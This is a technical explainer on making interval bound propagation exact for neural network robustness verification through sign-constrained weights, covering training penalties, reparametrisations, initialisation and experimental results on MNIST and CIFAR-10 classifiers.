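If the output is labeled plus, the output weights make the first hidden neuron plus and the second minus. The first row of $W_1$ then makes $x_1$ plus and $x_2$ minus. The second row has the signs minus and plus, as these labels require.

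The paths from $x_1$ have values $5$ and $9$, and those from $x_2$ have values $-10$ and $-12$, so $W_2W_1 = (14, -22)$. If both inputs range over $\pm 0.01$, the exact range is $\pm 0.36$. IBP computes radii of $0.03$ and $0.07$ for the hidden neurons and then $5 \times 0.03 + 3 \times 0.07 = 0.36$ for the output, which is exact. Changing the weight $4$ to $-4$ breaks the rule, because the paths from $x_2$ then have values $-10$ and $12$. The exact range shrinks to $\pm 0.16$ while the IBP bounds stay at $\pm 0.36$, so tightness falls from 1 to 0.44.

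The labels have long been used outside machine learning. *Quorum-Sensing Synchronization of Synthetic Toggle Switches* defines monotone chemical systems by splitting the variables into two groups, with no negative influence within a group and no positive influence between groups. As with the control loops above, the split requires that no cycle is negative, but here the direction of the connections is ignored. According to *Noise Tradeoffs, Stationary Information Flow, and Structural Balance in Unit-Birth Networks* (2026), a connected network has at most one such split, apart from reversing every label. A program can therefore test a network by labelling one neuron, following the non-zero weights outwards and looking for a contradiction. If some weights are zero, a successful labelling still proves that the bounds are exact, but a contradiction no longer proves that they are loose.

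Same-sign layers are the special case in which all neurons in a layer share a label. A layer's weights are non-negative if its input and output neurons have the same label, and non-positive if the labels differ.

Labels allow far more sign patterns than same-sign layers do, but still only a tiny share of all patterns. One of the networks that Lin and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs. It has 198,800 weights, so an unrestricted pattern requires 198,800 choices of sign. Same-sign layers require only three choices, one for each layer of weights. Labels allow 1,193 independent choices, one fewer than the 1,194 neurons (including inputs), because reversing every label gives the same pattern.

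In a linear network, labeling hidden neurons plus or minus adds no new functions. *Loop analysis of blood pressure/volume homeostasis* describes the standard trick of reversing a variable's sign, which also reverses the sign of every connection that enters or leaves it. Reversing every minus neuron therefore gives a network with non-negative weights and some inputs and outputs reversed. ReLUs prevent this simplification, because a reversed ReLU neuron computes $\min(0, z)$ instead of $\max(0, z)$.

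### Why the labels still work with ReLUs

In a same-sign network, the neurons reach their extremes at the lower and upper corners of the input box. In a labelled network, they reach them at a different pair of opposite corners, called the high and low corners here. At the high corner, every plus input is at its upper end and every minus input is at its lower end. At the low corner, these positions are reversed.

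At the high corner, every plus neuron reaches its maximum and every minus neuron its minimum. A plus neuron's positive weights come from plus neurons and its negative weights from minus neurons, so IBP computes its upper bound from the upper bounds of the plus neurons and the lower bounds of the minus neurons. The network reaches all these values at the high corner. The lower bound uses the values at the low corner, and for a minus neuron the corners are reversed. As in same-sign networks, the ReLUs preserve this property from layer to layer.

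If we add ReLUs to the hidden layer of the example above and let $x_1$ range over $[1,3]$ and $x_2$ over $[0,2]$, the hidden intervals are $[-3,3]$ and $[-9,5]$ before the ReLUs and $[0,3]$ and $[0,5]$ after them. IBP therefore bounds the output between $-15$ and $15$. The output reaches both bounds. It is $15$ at the high corner $(3,0)$, where the hidden neurons equal $3$ and $0$, and $-15$ at the low corner $(1,2)$, where they equal $0$ and $5$.

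For a particular box, labels are sufficient but not necessary for exact bounds. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the box contributes nothing to the output, so the signs of its weights do not matter there.

Labels also partly help with margins. If a classifier has two classes and the verifier merges the final subtraction into the last layer, the margin is a single output. Same-sign layers would force the margin to move in the same direction whichever pixel brightens. Labels let some pixels count for a class and others against it while keeping the margin's bounds exact. With more than two classes, exact bounds for every margin again force the classes into a fixed ranking if no merged weight is zero.

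### Pooling, skip connections and attention

Max pooling, which replaces a group of neurons with the largest value among them, preserves exactness if the whole group shares a label, because its output never falls when an input rises and all the inputs reach their upper bounds together. Pooling neurons with different labels can make the bounds inexact. If $x$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, the larger of $x$ and $-x$ lies in $[0,1]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$.

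Multiplying a neuron by a positive constant or adding any constant does not change its label. Multiplying it by a negative constant reverses the label, so the next layer's weights must have signs that fit the reversed label. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, one label per channel (the set of neurons that share a filter) is enough. All weights of a filter that read the same input channel must then have the same sign.

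A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer directly to that of a later one, creating extra paths that bypass the layers in between. The two neurons that it joins must have the same label. Fingerhut and colleagues use a function that shows what can otherwise go wrong:

$$y = x - 2\max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

We can treat $x$ as the skip connection and the rest as the branch it bypasses. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its exact range is $[0,1]$. The skip connection ranges over $[0,2]$ and the branch over $[-2,0]$, so adding their intervals gives $[-2,2]$. The bounds on each part are exact, but the tightness of their sum is only 0.25. In a same-sign network, a plain skip connection therefore doesn't loosen the bounds if it bypasses an even number of non-positive layers, but it can if it bypasses an odd number.

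Softmax attention, which transformer networks use to combine information from different positions, has no fixed labels. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Each share rises with its own score and falls with every other score. With three or more scores, these directions violate the two-by-two rule. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) uses the same directions to bound a share from below, taking the share's own term at its lower end and all other terms at their upper ends.

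Attention then uses the shares to average a value from each position. Raising a position's score raises the average if that position's value is above the current average, and lowers it if the value is below. The direction depends on the data, so no choice of weight signs can make it the same for every input. IBP also doesn't account for the shares adding up to one. If there are only two positions, both with the value 1, and each share ranges over $[0.4, 0.6]$, the average is always 1, but IBP computes $[0.8, 1.2]$.

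### How far are ordinary networks from exact bounds?

Tightness measures how close a network is to propagation invariance. In a ReLU network it varies from input to input, because inactive neurons block some paths. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness. They remove the neurons that are inactive at a given input, then compare how fast the exact range and the IBP bounds grow as the input radius increases from zero.

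This calculation ignores neurons that switch on or off within a larger box, but the resulting error is small. On a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, local tightness differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

Training usually starts from random weights, and Mao and colleagues calculate the expected tightness at that point. Suppose all weights in a two-layer linear network come from normal distributions with mean zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in the two layers. With $d$ hidden neurons, $d$ paths connect each input to each output. The absolute values of these paths add up to $\tfrac{2}{\pi}d\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$ on average. The paths themselves have random signs and mostly cancel, so the absolute value of their sum averages only about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}\;\sigma_1\sigma_2$.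 Dividing the expected exact width by the expected IBP width gives

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Hidden neurons | Expected tightness at initialisation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.089 |
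| 500 | 0.056 |

At a width of 500, the IBP bounds are about 18 times as wide as the exact range after only two layers.

Depth makes the bounds much looser. Mao and colleagues group the layers into pairs and show that each pair multiplies the expected tightness by at most $\tau(d)$, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the narrowest hidden layer. A network of $L$ linear layers therefore has an expected tightness of at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. For six layers of weights and a width of 200, the size of the largest digit network that Lin and colleagues trained, this limit is about 0.0007. The IBP bounds of a linear network of that size would start out more than 1,400 times too wide. They can be even looser, because the limit includes only the cancellation within each pair.

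Rescaling the initial weights does not help, since $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ drop out of the ratio. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed an initialisation that keeps the width of the IBP bounds constant from layer to layer. This prevents the bounds from exploding at the start of training, but it shrinks the exact range by the same factor. When Mao and colleagues added layers in their experiments, tightness still fell by orders of magnitude.

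ReLUs make the interval bounds slightly tighter. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, each hidden neuron of a random two-layer network is inactive half the time. Half the paths disappear, which halves the IBP width but reduces the exact width only by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Tightness therefore rises by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, to roughly 0.08 at a network width of 500. In simulations, Mao and colleagues found factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

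A network can avoid this decline even if some of its weights have the wrong sign. Suppose that all weights have the same magnitude and that each one independently fits a given labelling with probability $p$. In a wide linear network with $L$ layers, tightness is then about $(2p-1)^L$ because of the surplus of paths with the right sign, and it does not depend on the width. If 90% of the weights fit, tightness is about 0.64 for two layers and 0.26 for six. If 99% fit, it is about 0.96 and 0.89. In a randomly initialised network, only about half the weights fit any labelling chosen in advance, so training has to make the rest fit.

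## How can training push a layer's weights towards one sign?

Training can correct wrong signs with a soft or a hard constraint. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss for weights with the wrong sign. A hard constraint computes the weights with a formula that cannot produce the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues used a penalty on negative weights.

### The penalty on negative weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Lin and colleagues combine the original loss $L_o$ with a verification loss $L_v$:

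$$L = \alpha L_o + (1-\alpha) L_v .$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between the original loss $L_o$ and the verification loss $L_v$. At $\alpha = 0.99$, $L_v$ has about a hundredth of the weight of $L_o$, at $0.9$ a ninth, and at $0.7$ three sevenths. Lin and colleagues reason that large networks have more weights than their task needs, so many different sets of weights give a similar $L_o$, and including $L_v$ can steer training towards a set that is easy to verify. The user trains at several values of $\alpha$ and picks an acceptable compromise.

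For a network with $M$ layers of weights, the verification loss is

$$L_v = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \gamma\,\|W_i^n\| + (1-\gamma)\,\|W_i^p\| .$$

$W_i^n$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$ with every positive entry replaced by zero, and $W_i^p$ is the weight matrix with every negative entry replaced by zero. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty does not apply to biases.

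The number $\gamma$ divides the penalty between positive and negative weights. At $\gamma = 1$ it penalises only negative weights, and below $0.5$ it penalises positive weights more than negative ones. Lin and colleagues used $0.9$ because at that value they could train networks with very small negative weights and still get high accuracy. They warn that on harder tasks even a value slightly above $0.5$ might hurt training a lot.

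At $\gamma = 0.9$, the positive weights still carry a tenth of the penalty. This share works like the weight-norm penalties that developers commonly use against overfitting, and Lin and colleagues expected it to improve accuracy on new images. It also keeps the positive weights small, which a deep same-sign network needs.

Lin and colleagues considered forbidding negative weights but feared that this would restrict training too much. They instead used an idea from Lagrangian relaxation, an optimisation technique that replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. The network can then keep a negative weight if it lowers $L_o$ by more than the penalty.

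Penalising only the negative weights is an older idea. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) applied it to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and trained them one layer at a time. The aim was to learn a representation built from parts of the data, and the work did not involve verification.

### How strongly does the penalty pull?

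For example, in a layer with weights $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ -0.3,\ -0.4)$, the positive weights have norm 1 and the negative weights have norm 0.5, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalty is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$. The penalty's gradient with respect to a weight $w$ is $\gamma w / \|W^n\|$ if $w$ is negative and $(1-\gamma)\, w / \|W^p\|$ if it is positive.

| Weight | Gradient at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gradient at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
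|---|---|---|
| $0.6$ | $0.06$ | $0.30$ |
| $0.8$ | $0.08$ | $0.40$ |
| $-0.3$ | $-0.54$ | $-0.30$ |
| $-0.4$ | $-0.72$ | $-0.40$ |

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient (here also multiplied by $1-\alpha$). At $\gamma = 0.9$ the negative weights therefore rise quickly towards zero while the positive ones shrink slowly.

The gradients on the two negative weights have a combined length of $\sqrt{0.54^2 + 0.72^2} = 0.9$, which is $\gamma$. This length does not depend on the weights' size. When the weights have shrunk to $-0.03$ and $-0.04$, their gradients are still $-0.54$ and $-0.72$. If Lin and colleagues had squared the norms, the gradient would be $2\gamma w$. It would start at the same values in this example, but at these smaller weights it would have shrunk to $-0.054$ and $-0.072$.

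A squared penalty pushes a negative weight upward less strongly as the weight approaches zero. If the original loss pushes the weight downward, the two pushes balance at some small negative value. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) reports that a squared penalty left many weights slightly negative. Adding a second penalty, proportional to the weights' absolute values, made most of them non-negative.

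The unsquared norm can hold a layer's whole negative group at zero if the original loss has small enough gradients for those weights. The square root of the sum of the squared gradients must be at most $(1-\alpha)\gamma/\alpha$, which is 0.1 if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.9. In practice, training moves in finite steps and each batch of images gives a slightly different gradient, so weights jitter around zero instead of stopping there. In Lin and colleagues' trained networks, some negative weights remained, but they were close to zero.

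The constant pull is divided among the weights in the group. In the digit network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, the first layer has 156,800 weights. If half of them are negative and equally large, the pull on each is $0.9/\sqrt{78{,}400}$, or about 0.003. In the last layer, which has 2,000 weights, the same calculation gives 0.028, nearly nine times as much.

At $\gamma = 0.5$, reversing every sign in a layer leaves the penalty unchanged, but mixing signs increases it. The penalty for the four example weights is 0.75, compared with 0.56 for a same-sign layer with the same overall norm. If the penalty acted alone, the positive and negative weights would lose norm at the same rate, and the group with the smaller norm would reach zero first. Setting $\gamma = 0.5$ might therefore let each layer end up with whichever sign works better for the task. Lin and colleagues did not try this,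 and in a large random layer the two groups start with almost equal norms, so the penalty would do little at first to favour either sign.

Small weights of the wrong sign that remain after training can still do damage. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports worse results from regularisation and suggests this is because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one. A weight of $-0.01$ followed by a weight of $50$ gives a path value of $-0.5$, but a penalty on individual weights is tiny for the $-0.01$. IBP's error depends on such products. The explanation is uncertain, because penalising the neurons' activations, or the individual products in each sum, did not significantly improve the malware classifiers.

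### Building the sign into the weights

Unlike the penalty, a hard constraint that keeps every weight non-negative guarantees that IBP is exact, regardless of the training data or how well training went.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) makes the same distinction between soft and hard methods for monotone networks, whose outputs never fall when an input rises. It criticises soft methods because they usually apply their penalty at the training examples, so monotonicity may fail elsewhere. This criticism does not apply to Lin and colleagues' penalty, which acts on the weights. If this penalty removed every negative weight, the bounds would be exact everywhere. A developer could also set any remaining negative weights to zero after training, but would then have to check the accuracy again.

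Most hard constraints use a reparametrisation, in which the optimiser trains a free number $v$ and the network uses the weight $w = g(v)$, where $g$ never returns a negative value. By the chain rule, the gradient for $v$ is the gradient for $w$ times the slope $g'(v)$. The resulting change in $v$ then changes $w$ by $g'(v)$ times as much, so under plain gradient descent the weight moves $g'(v)^2$ times as fast as an unconstrained weight.

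| Method | Relative speed at weight $w$ | Speed at $w = 0.01$ | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, $w = \lvert v\rvert$ | $1$ | $1$ | The slope is undefined, so the programmer must choose one |
| Square, $w = v^2$ | $4w$ | $0.04$ | The weight is stuck |
| Exponential, $w = e^v$ | $w^2$ | $0.0001$ | The weight never reaches zero |
| Softplus, $w = \ln(1 + e^v)$ | $(1 - e^{-w})^2$ | $0.0001$ | The weight never reaches zero |
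| Clipping negative weights to zero after each step | $1$ | $1$ | The weight can leave zero if the gradient pushes it up |

With the square, exponential and softplus, a weight that becomes small early in training takes a long time to grow again. The Adam optimiser reduces this effect because it divides each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients, which largely removes one of the two slope factors.

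*CANN-EUCLID* (2026), which trains networks to model how materials respond to deformation, uses the softplus to avoid constrained optimisation, which standard optimisers such as Adam are not designed for. With the softplus, the optimiser can move $v$ anywhere on the real line without violating the sign constraint.

Fingerhut and colleagues use the absolute value $|v|$ as the weight. The derivative at $v = 0$ can be any number between $-1$ and $1$, and they set it to $1$ because a derivative of 0 would leave a weight at exactly zero stuck there. If the loss keeps pushing a weight down, $v$ passes through zero, $|v|$ starts to rise, and the next steps push $v$ back, so the weight hovers just above zero.

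Clipping leaves the gradient unchanged and sets weights of the wrong sign to zero afterwards. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (2021) did this after every step of Adam, for autoencoders with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. Fingerhut and colleagues clipped only once every 30 epochs (passes through the training data). After 120 epochs, 32.3% of the weights were exactly zero, and the $R^2$ score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, had fallen from 0.98 to 0.76. Clipping after every step could well do better, because in 30 epochs a network can come to depend on negative weights that the next clip sets to zero.

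*Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Hoedt and Klambauer, 2023) provides a more direct comparison. Input-convex networks have non-negative weights in every layer after the first. The first layer can mix signs, but these networks pose the same training problem as fully same-sign ones. Hoedt and Klambauer trained fully connected versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tuned each variant separately.

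| Constraint | Accuracy, default initialisation | Accuracy, Hoedt and Klambauer's initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | – |
| Clipping | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| Exponential | 48.4% | 55.1% |

With the default initialization, the exponential method scored more than six percentage points lower than clipping. A suitable initialization removed almost all of that gap. On MNIST, every variant scored between 98.0% and 98.6%, so the dataset is too easy to show which method is better.

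### Where should the weights start?

Standard initialisation relies on the cancellation that same-sign weights rule out. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs with average value $m$, its weights have mean $\mu_w$, and its bias has mean $\mu_b$. Hoedt and Klambauer give the expected value before the activation function as

$$n\,\mu_w\,m + \mu_b .$$

Ordinary random weights have mean zero, so the first term is zero. The sum then varies around zero, and weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$ keep that variation about the same from layer to layer. If we take the absolute values of the same weights, their mean becomes about $0.8/\sqrt n$, and the expected sum is $0.8\sqrt n$ times the average input. With $n = 200$ inputs, each layer multiplies the average by about 11, so five layers multiply it by about 180,000.

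Such growth also occurs in real networks. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrote the trained image classifier VGG16 as two parallel streams with non-negative weights. Without rescaling along the way, values in the late layers grew to the order of $10^{18}$.

Another problem is that a network with non-negative weights and zero biases starts training as a purely linear function of the image. Pixel values are never negative, so the input to every ReLU is also non-negative, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

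S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid prevent the growth, but they let hardly any gradient through when the sums are large, because large sums fall on the flat part of the curve, where the slope is almost zero. Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient at initialisation in networks 128 neurons wide, over 20 random starts, on the task of learning $\cos(x) + x$.

| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
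|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Activation switch | 0.010 | 1.26 |

With ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, every gradient was zero and the network could not learn at all.

The activation switch in the last row is Sartor and colleagues' own remedy. They leave the weights free and adapt the activation to each weight's sign. If $W^+$ holds the positive weights, $W^-$ the negative ones and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a layer with input $x$ computes

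$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b .$$

For a ReLU and a weight of $-3$, the term is $-3\max(0, -x)$, which equals $-3$ at $x = -1$ and $0$ at every $x \ge 0$. The term never decreases as $x$ increases, even though the weight is negative, so the whole layer behaves like one with non-negative weights.

This works at initialisation because positive weights contribute positive amounts and negative weights contribute negative ones, which can cancel and keep the sums moderate. All these contributions still move in the same direction when an input rises, and IBP's error depends only on the directions. Under the plus and minus labels, $\sigma(x)$ is a plus neuron and $\sigma(-x)$ is a minus neuron, and every weight into the next layer has the sign that its labels require. IBP is therefore exact for these layers too, though Sartor and colleagues were interested in monotone predictions, not verification.

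They trained all their networks with PyTorch's default initialisation and needed no special tuning. With the switch, the average gradient still rises by a factor of about 126 between 4 and 10 layers, compared with about 935 in the plain ReLU network.

Fingerhut and colleagues keep the absolute values and change the scale instead. They draw each weight from a normal distribution, take its absolute value, and scale it so that the mean weight is $c/n$ with $c = 1.4$. The expected sum is then $1.4$ times the average input at any width. In their networks of up to eight layers, all layer outputs stayed between 0.3 and 6 in magnitude. The method is sensitive to $c$, and at $c = 5$ the network failed to fit even a function of one variable. If nothing limited the signals, eight layers would multiply the average by about 15 at $c = 1.4$ and by about 390,000 at $c = 5$.

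Even with a correct average, every neuron in the layer computes nearly the same value, because a sum of many small non-negative terms is close to a plain average of the inputs. If a layer has 200 inputs of equal size, Fingerhut and colleagues' rule gives sums that vary by only about 5% from neuron to neuron. For their own layers, which had 32 neurons, the figure is 13%.

Hoedt and Klambauer address this similarity by drawing weights from a log-normal distribution, in which most values are tiny and a few are large. They choose the distribution so that any two neurons in a layer have a correlation of one half. A negative starting bias brings the average sum back to zero. For 200 inputs, their formulas give a mean weight of 0.009, a standard deviation of 0.07 and a bias of $-0.74$. The sums then vary by about 54% before the bias is added. Same-sign layers can use this scheme unchanged because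 their biases are free.

Both parts of the scheme are necessary. When Hoedt and Klambauer changed only the biases, training sped up at first but then stalled at the same loss as with the default initialisation. In deep networks, the correlation does not stay at one half. It tends to drift towards 1 in layers with more than about 17 neurons, so the scheme only postpones the problem. There are still no good results for convolutional layers.

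Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread during training, might also help. Sartor and colleagues point out that it preserves monotonicity if its scale factor stays positive, but they did not test it.

A penalty avoids most of these difficulties because training can start from ordinary random weights and gradually remove the negative ones, though correcting half the weights takes time. In the malware study, starting from absolute values made the penalised networks converge much faster but did not significantly improve their final performance.

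### Different penalties and signs for different layers

Lin and colleagues applied the same penalty to every layer and left other choices for future work. Most of these choices fit into a slightly more general formula:

$$L_v = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i\bigl(\gamma_i\,\|W_i^n\| + (1-\gamma_i)\,\|W_i^p\|\bigr).$$

A larger $\lambda_i$ penalises layer $i$ more heavily, and a $\gamma_i$ below 0.5 pushes its weights towards negative values.

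Lin and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty for large layers, because they add more interval error, and for early layers, because later layers magnify their error. The case for large layers is strong because, with equal $\lambda_i$, the first layer of the digit network gets the weakest pull per weight, although it contains almost 80% of the weights.

The case for prioritising early layers depends on the verifier. If only the output bounds matter, a layer's position makes no difference: by the earlier estimate for wide linear networks, any layer with 90% of its signs right multiplies the tightness by about 0.8. But tools such as Fast-and-Complete also need tight intervals at every hidden ReLU. Wrong signs in the first layer loosen the intervals from the second hidden layer onwards, while wrong signs in the last layer affect only the outputs.

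Lin and colleagues also thought that training might go better if some layers had only negative weights and others only positive ones. This mix allows a ReLU network to compute more functions, but the negative layers are hard to initialise. A hidden layer receives non-negative values from the ReLUs before it. If its weights are all negative and its biases are zero, every weighted sum is at most zero, every ReLU in the layer returns zero, and no gradient reaches the weights. Positive starting biases can prevent this, though Sartor and colleagues caution that they need careful tuning.

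A designer can get the same effect without negative weights by varying the activation function. Sartor and colleagues show that two neighbouring non-positive layers with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two non-negative layers with the reflected function $\min(0, z)$ between them. Fingerhut and colleagues assign the activation functions by hand, giving a third of the neurons in each hidden layer the ReLU, a third its reflection and a third the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent. With the activation switch, training determines the function separately for each weight.

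These are hard constraints, however. Nobody seems to have published a test of Lin and colleagues' penalty with different strengths or signs in different layers.

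## What happened when same-sign training was tested?

In 2022, Lin and colleagues published the first test of their penalty in a volume of essays honoring the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger. With the penalty, a verifier finished on many more images before its time limit. Accuracy fell slightly with a weak penalty and a lot with a strong one. But the penalty also made the weights smaller, and the experiment had no control to separate the effect of smaller weights from the effect of matching signs.

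### Four networks and two losses

Lin and colleagues trained three fully connected networks on MNIST and one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network is far larger than the MNIST networks. It has a convolutional layer with 8 filters (6,728 neurons), another with 16 filters (10,816 neurons), and a fully connected layer of 128 neurons.

| Network | Accuracy without penalty | $\epsilon$, accuracy loss only | $\epsilon$, IBP term added | Time limit per image |
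|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 50 | 95.6% | 20/255 | 25/255 | 60 s |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 200 | 95.8% | 15/255 | 20/255 | 60 s |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 200 | 97.5% | 8/255 | 15/255 | 60 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.38% | 3/255 | 3/255 | 120 s |

The accuracies are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. They are modest for MNIST, where Hoedt and Klambauer's fully connected networks all scored at least 98.0%.

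The original loss $L_o$ took two forms. The first was cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The second added an IBP term:

$$L_o = \beta L_{CE} + (1-\beta) L_{IBP}.$$

Here $L_{IBP}$ is the size of the output intervals that IBP computes for boxes around the training images. This term already penalizes wide intervals, so the second form tests whether the sign penalty still helps. On MNIST the boxes had a radius of 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 grey levels. The three MNIST networks, from smallest to largest, had $\beta = 0.84$, $0.96$ and $0.97$. Larger networks need a higher $\beta$ because their output intervals can be very wide.

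For each trained network, Lin and colleagues drew 200 test images at random and ran the verifier Fast-and-Complete on those that the network classified correctly. Verifiability is the share of images on which the verifier finished in time. The researchers chose each $\epsilon$ to make the task neither too easy nor too hard, so the rows of the table are not comparable with one another. For instance, the five-layer network was tested against much smaller changes than the two-layer networks.

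They estimated robustness separately with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image towards a misclassification while keeping it inside the box. They measured robustness as the share of 1,000 test images whose predicted class did not change under the attack. This overestimates true robustness when the attack misses counterexamples.

### Verifiability rose, and accuracy eventually collapsed

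As intended, the penalty brought the negative weights in the digit networks almost to zero. Without it, the weights in these networks formed a bell curve around zero. The penalty also made the negative weights in the CIFAR-10 network much smaller in magnitude.

Verifiability rose in every setting as $\alpha$ fell from 1. It reached about 90% in the two-layer digit networks trained without the IBP term, the only level that Lin and colleagues state as a number, since they present the trade-off as curves. Lowering $\alpha$ slightly below 1 already raised verifiability substantially, with a minor loss of accuracy. At lower values, they describe an inflection point beyond which the losses in accuracy and robustness become prohibitive. With only 200 images, a verifiability near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small changes along the curves could be noise.

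How far $\alpha$ could fall depended on the network. Without the IBP term, the curves for the two-layer network of width 200 extend down to $\alpha = 0.5$, where the penalty and the original loss have equal weight. For the five-layer network with the IBP term, they stop at $0.95$, where the penalty has a nineteenth of the original loss's weight. Even within that range, results varied greatly between seeds once $\alpha$ fell below some threshold. Lin and colleagues attribute the variation to the difficulty of balancing accuracy, the IBP term and the sign penalty in a large network. The penalty formula may also contribute, because it adds up one norm per layer of weights. The five-layer network has six terms and the two-layer networks have three, so the same $\alpha$ probably means a heavier penalty for the five-layer network.

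The CIFAR-10 network followed the same trend, with more variation between seeds. Its robustness improved under both losses. On MNIST, robustness improved with the plain loss but fell somewhat when the loss included the IBP term, which had already made these networks much more robust.

### Disproofs count as successes

Verifiability counts disproofs as well as proofs, because a counterexample also settles the question. A fragile network can therefore score very well. Lin and colleagues measured robustness to make sure the penalty was not simply producing networks that were easy to refute.

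With the plain loss, robustness rose along with verifiability, so the attack found fewer counterexamples and most of the newly finished cases were probably proofs. The MNIST results with the IBP term are harder to interpret. Robustness fell while verifiability rose, so some of the newly finished cases may be disproofs.

If, for example, a verifier finishes on 90% of a set of images and PGD changes the predicted class on 30% of the set, the verifier can have proved at most 70% of the images robust, and may have proved far fewer. Lin and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved robust, which would have removed this uncertainty.

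A useless network can also look excellent on both robustness and verifiability. If the penalty drove every weight to zero, only the biases would remain, and every image would get the same scores. No perturbation could change the prediction, and the verifier would finish at once on every image that belonged to the predicted class. The failure would show only in the accuracy curve, which would be at about 10% for ten equally common classes.

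A smaller ambiguity is that Lin and colleagues do not say whether the 200 images in the denominator include the misclassified ones, which the verifier skipped. If they do, verifiability can never exceed accuracy on the 200, and part of any fall in verifiability at low $\alpha$ would just reflect lost accuracy.

### Smaller weights or matching signs?

Every curve starts at $\alpha = 1$, where there is no weight penalty. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the weights smaller and also makes the ones that remain large agree in sign. Lin and colleagues report results only for $\gamma = 0.9$. A run at $\gamma = 0.5$, which penalises both signs equally, would have shown the effect of smaller weights alone.

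A two-layer linear network shows why this control matters. It has 200 hidden neurons and weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and one input varies by up to 1 in either direction. The first row below comes from the formulas that Mao and colleagues derived for random weights, and the other two rows come from the same reasoning.

| Weights | IBP radius | Exact radius | Tightness |
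|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | 127 | 11 | 0.09 |
| A random half of each layer set to zero | 32 | 6 | 0.18 |
| All negative weights set to zero | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Removing half the weights in each layer leaves about a quarter of the paths, so the IBP radius falls to a quarter. As before, the signs of the remaining weights affect only the exact radius, which is more than five times as large in the last row as in the row above. Matching signs here does not produce the narrower bounds that a proof needs.

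Matching signs change what happens when a proof fails. If the bound on a score is exact, some input in the box produces the bad value, so a failed proof comes with a counterexample. Results that would have been "unknown" become disproofs, which raises verifiability even though the verifier has proved nothing more.

Narrower bounds don't make a network easier to verify if the margin shrinks in proportion. For example, halving all the weights and biases of the last layer halves both the width of the output bounds and the margin, so the same properties can be proved as before. But cross-entropy loss is lower when margins are larger, so training with a weight penalty favours networks that reach large margins with small weights. Those networks should be easier to verify whatever the signs of their weights.

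*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence for this. Xiao and colleagues trained digit networks on adversarial examples, then added $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty on the absolute values of all weights that pushes many of them to zero and treats both signs alike. The perturbation was $\epsilon = 0.1$, almost the same as the largest that Lin and colleagues used.

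| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With $\ell_1$ regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With removal of small weights as well | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |

These percentages include only proofs. The first row had a time limit of one hour per image and covered only 100 images, while the others had two minutes per image and covered all 10,000. Equal time limits would probably have widened the gap in proofs.

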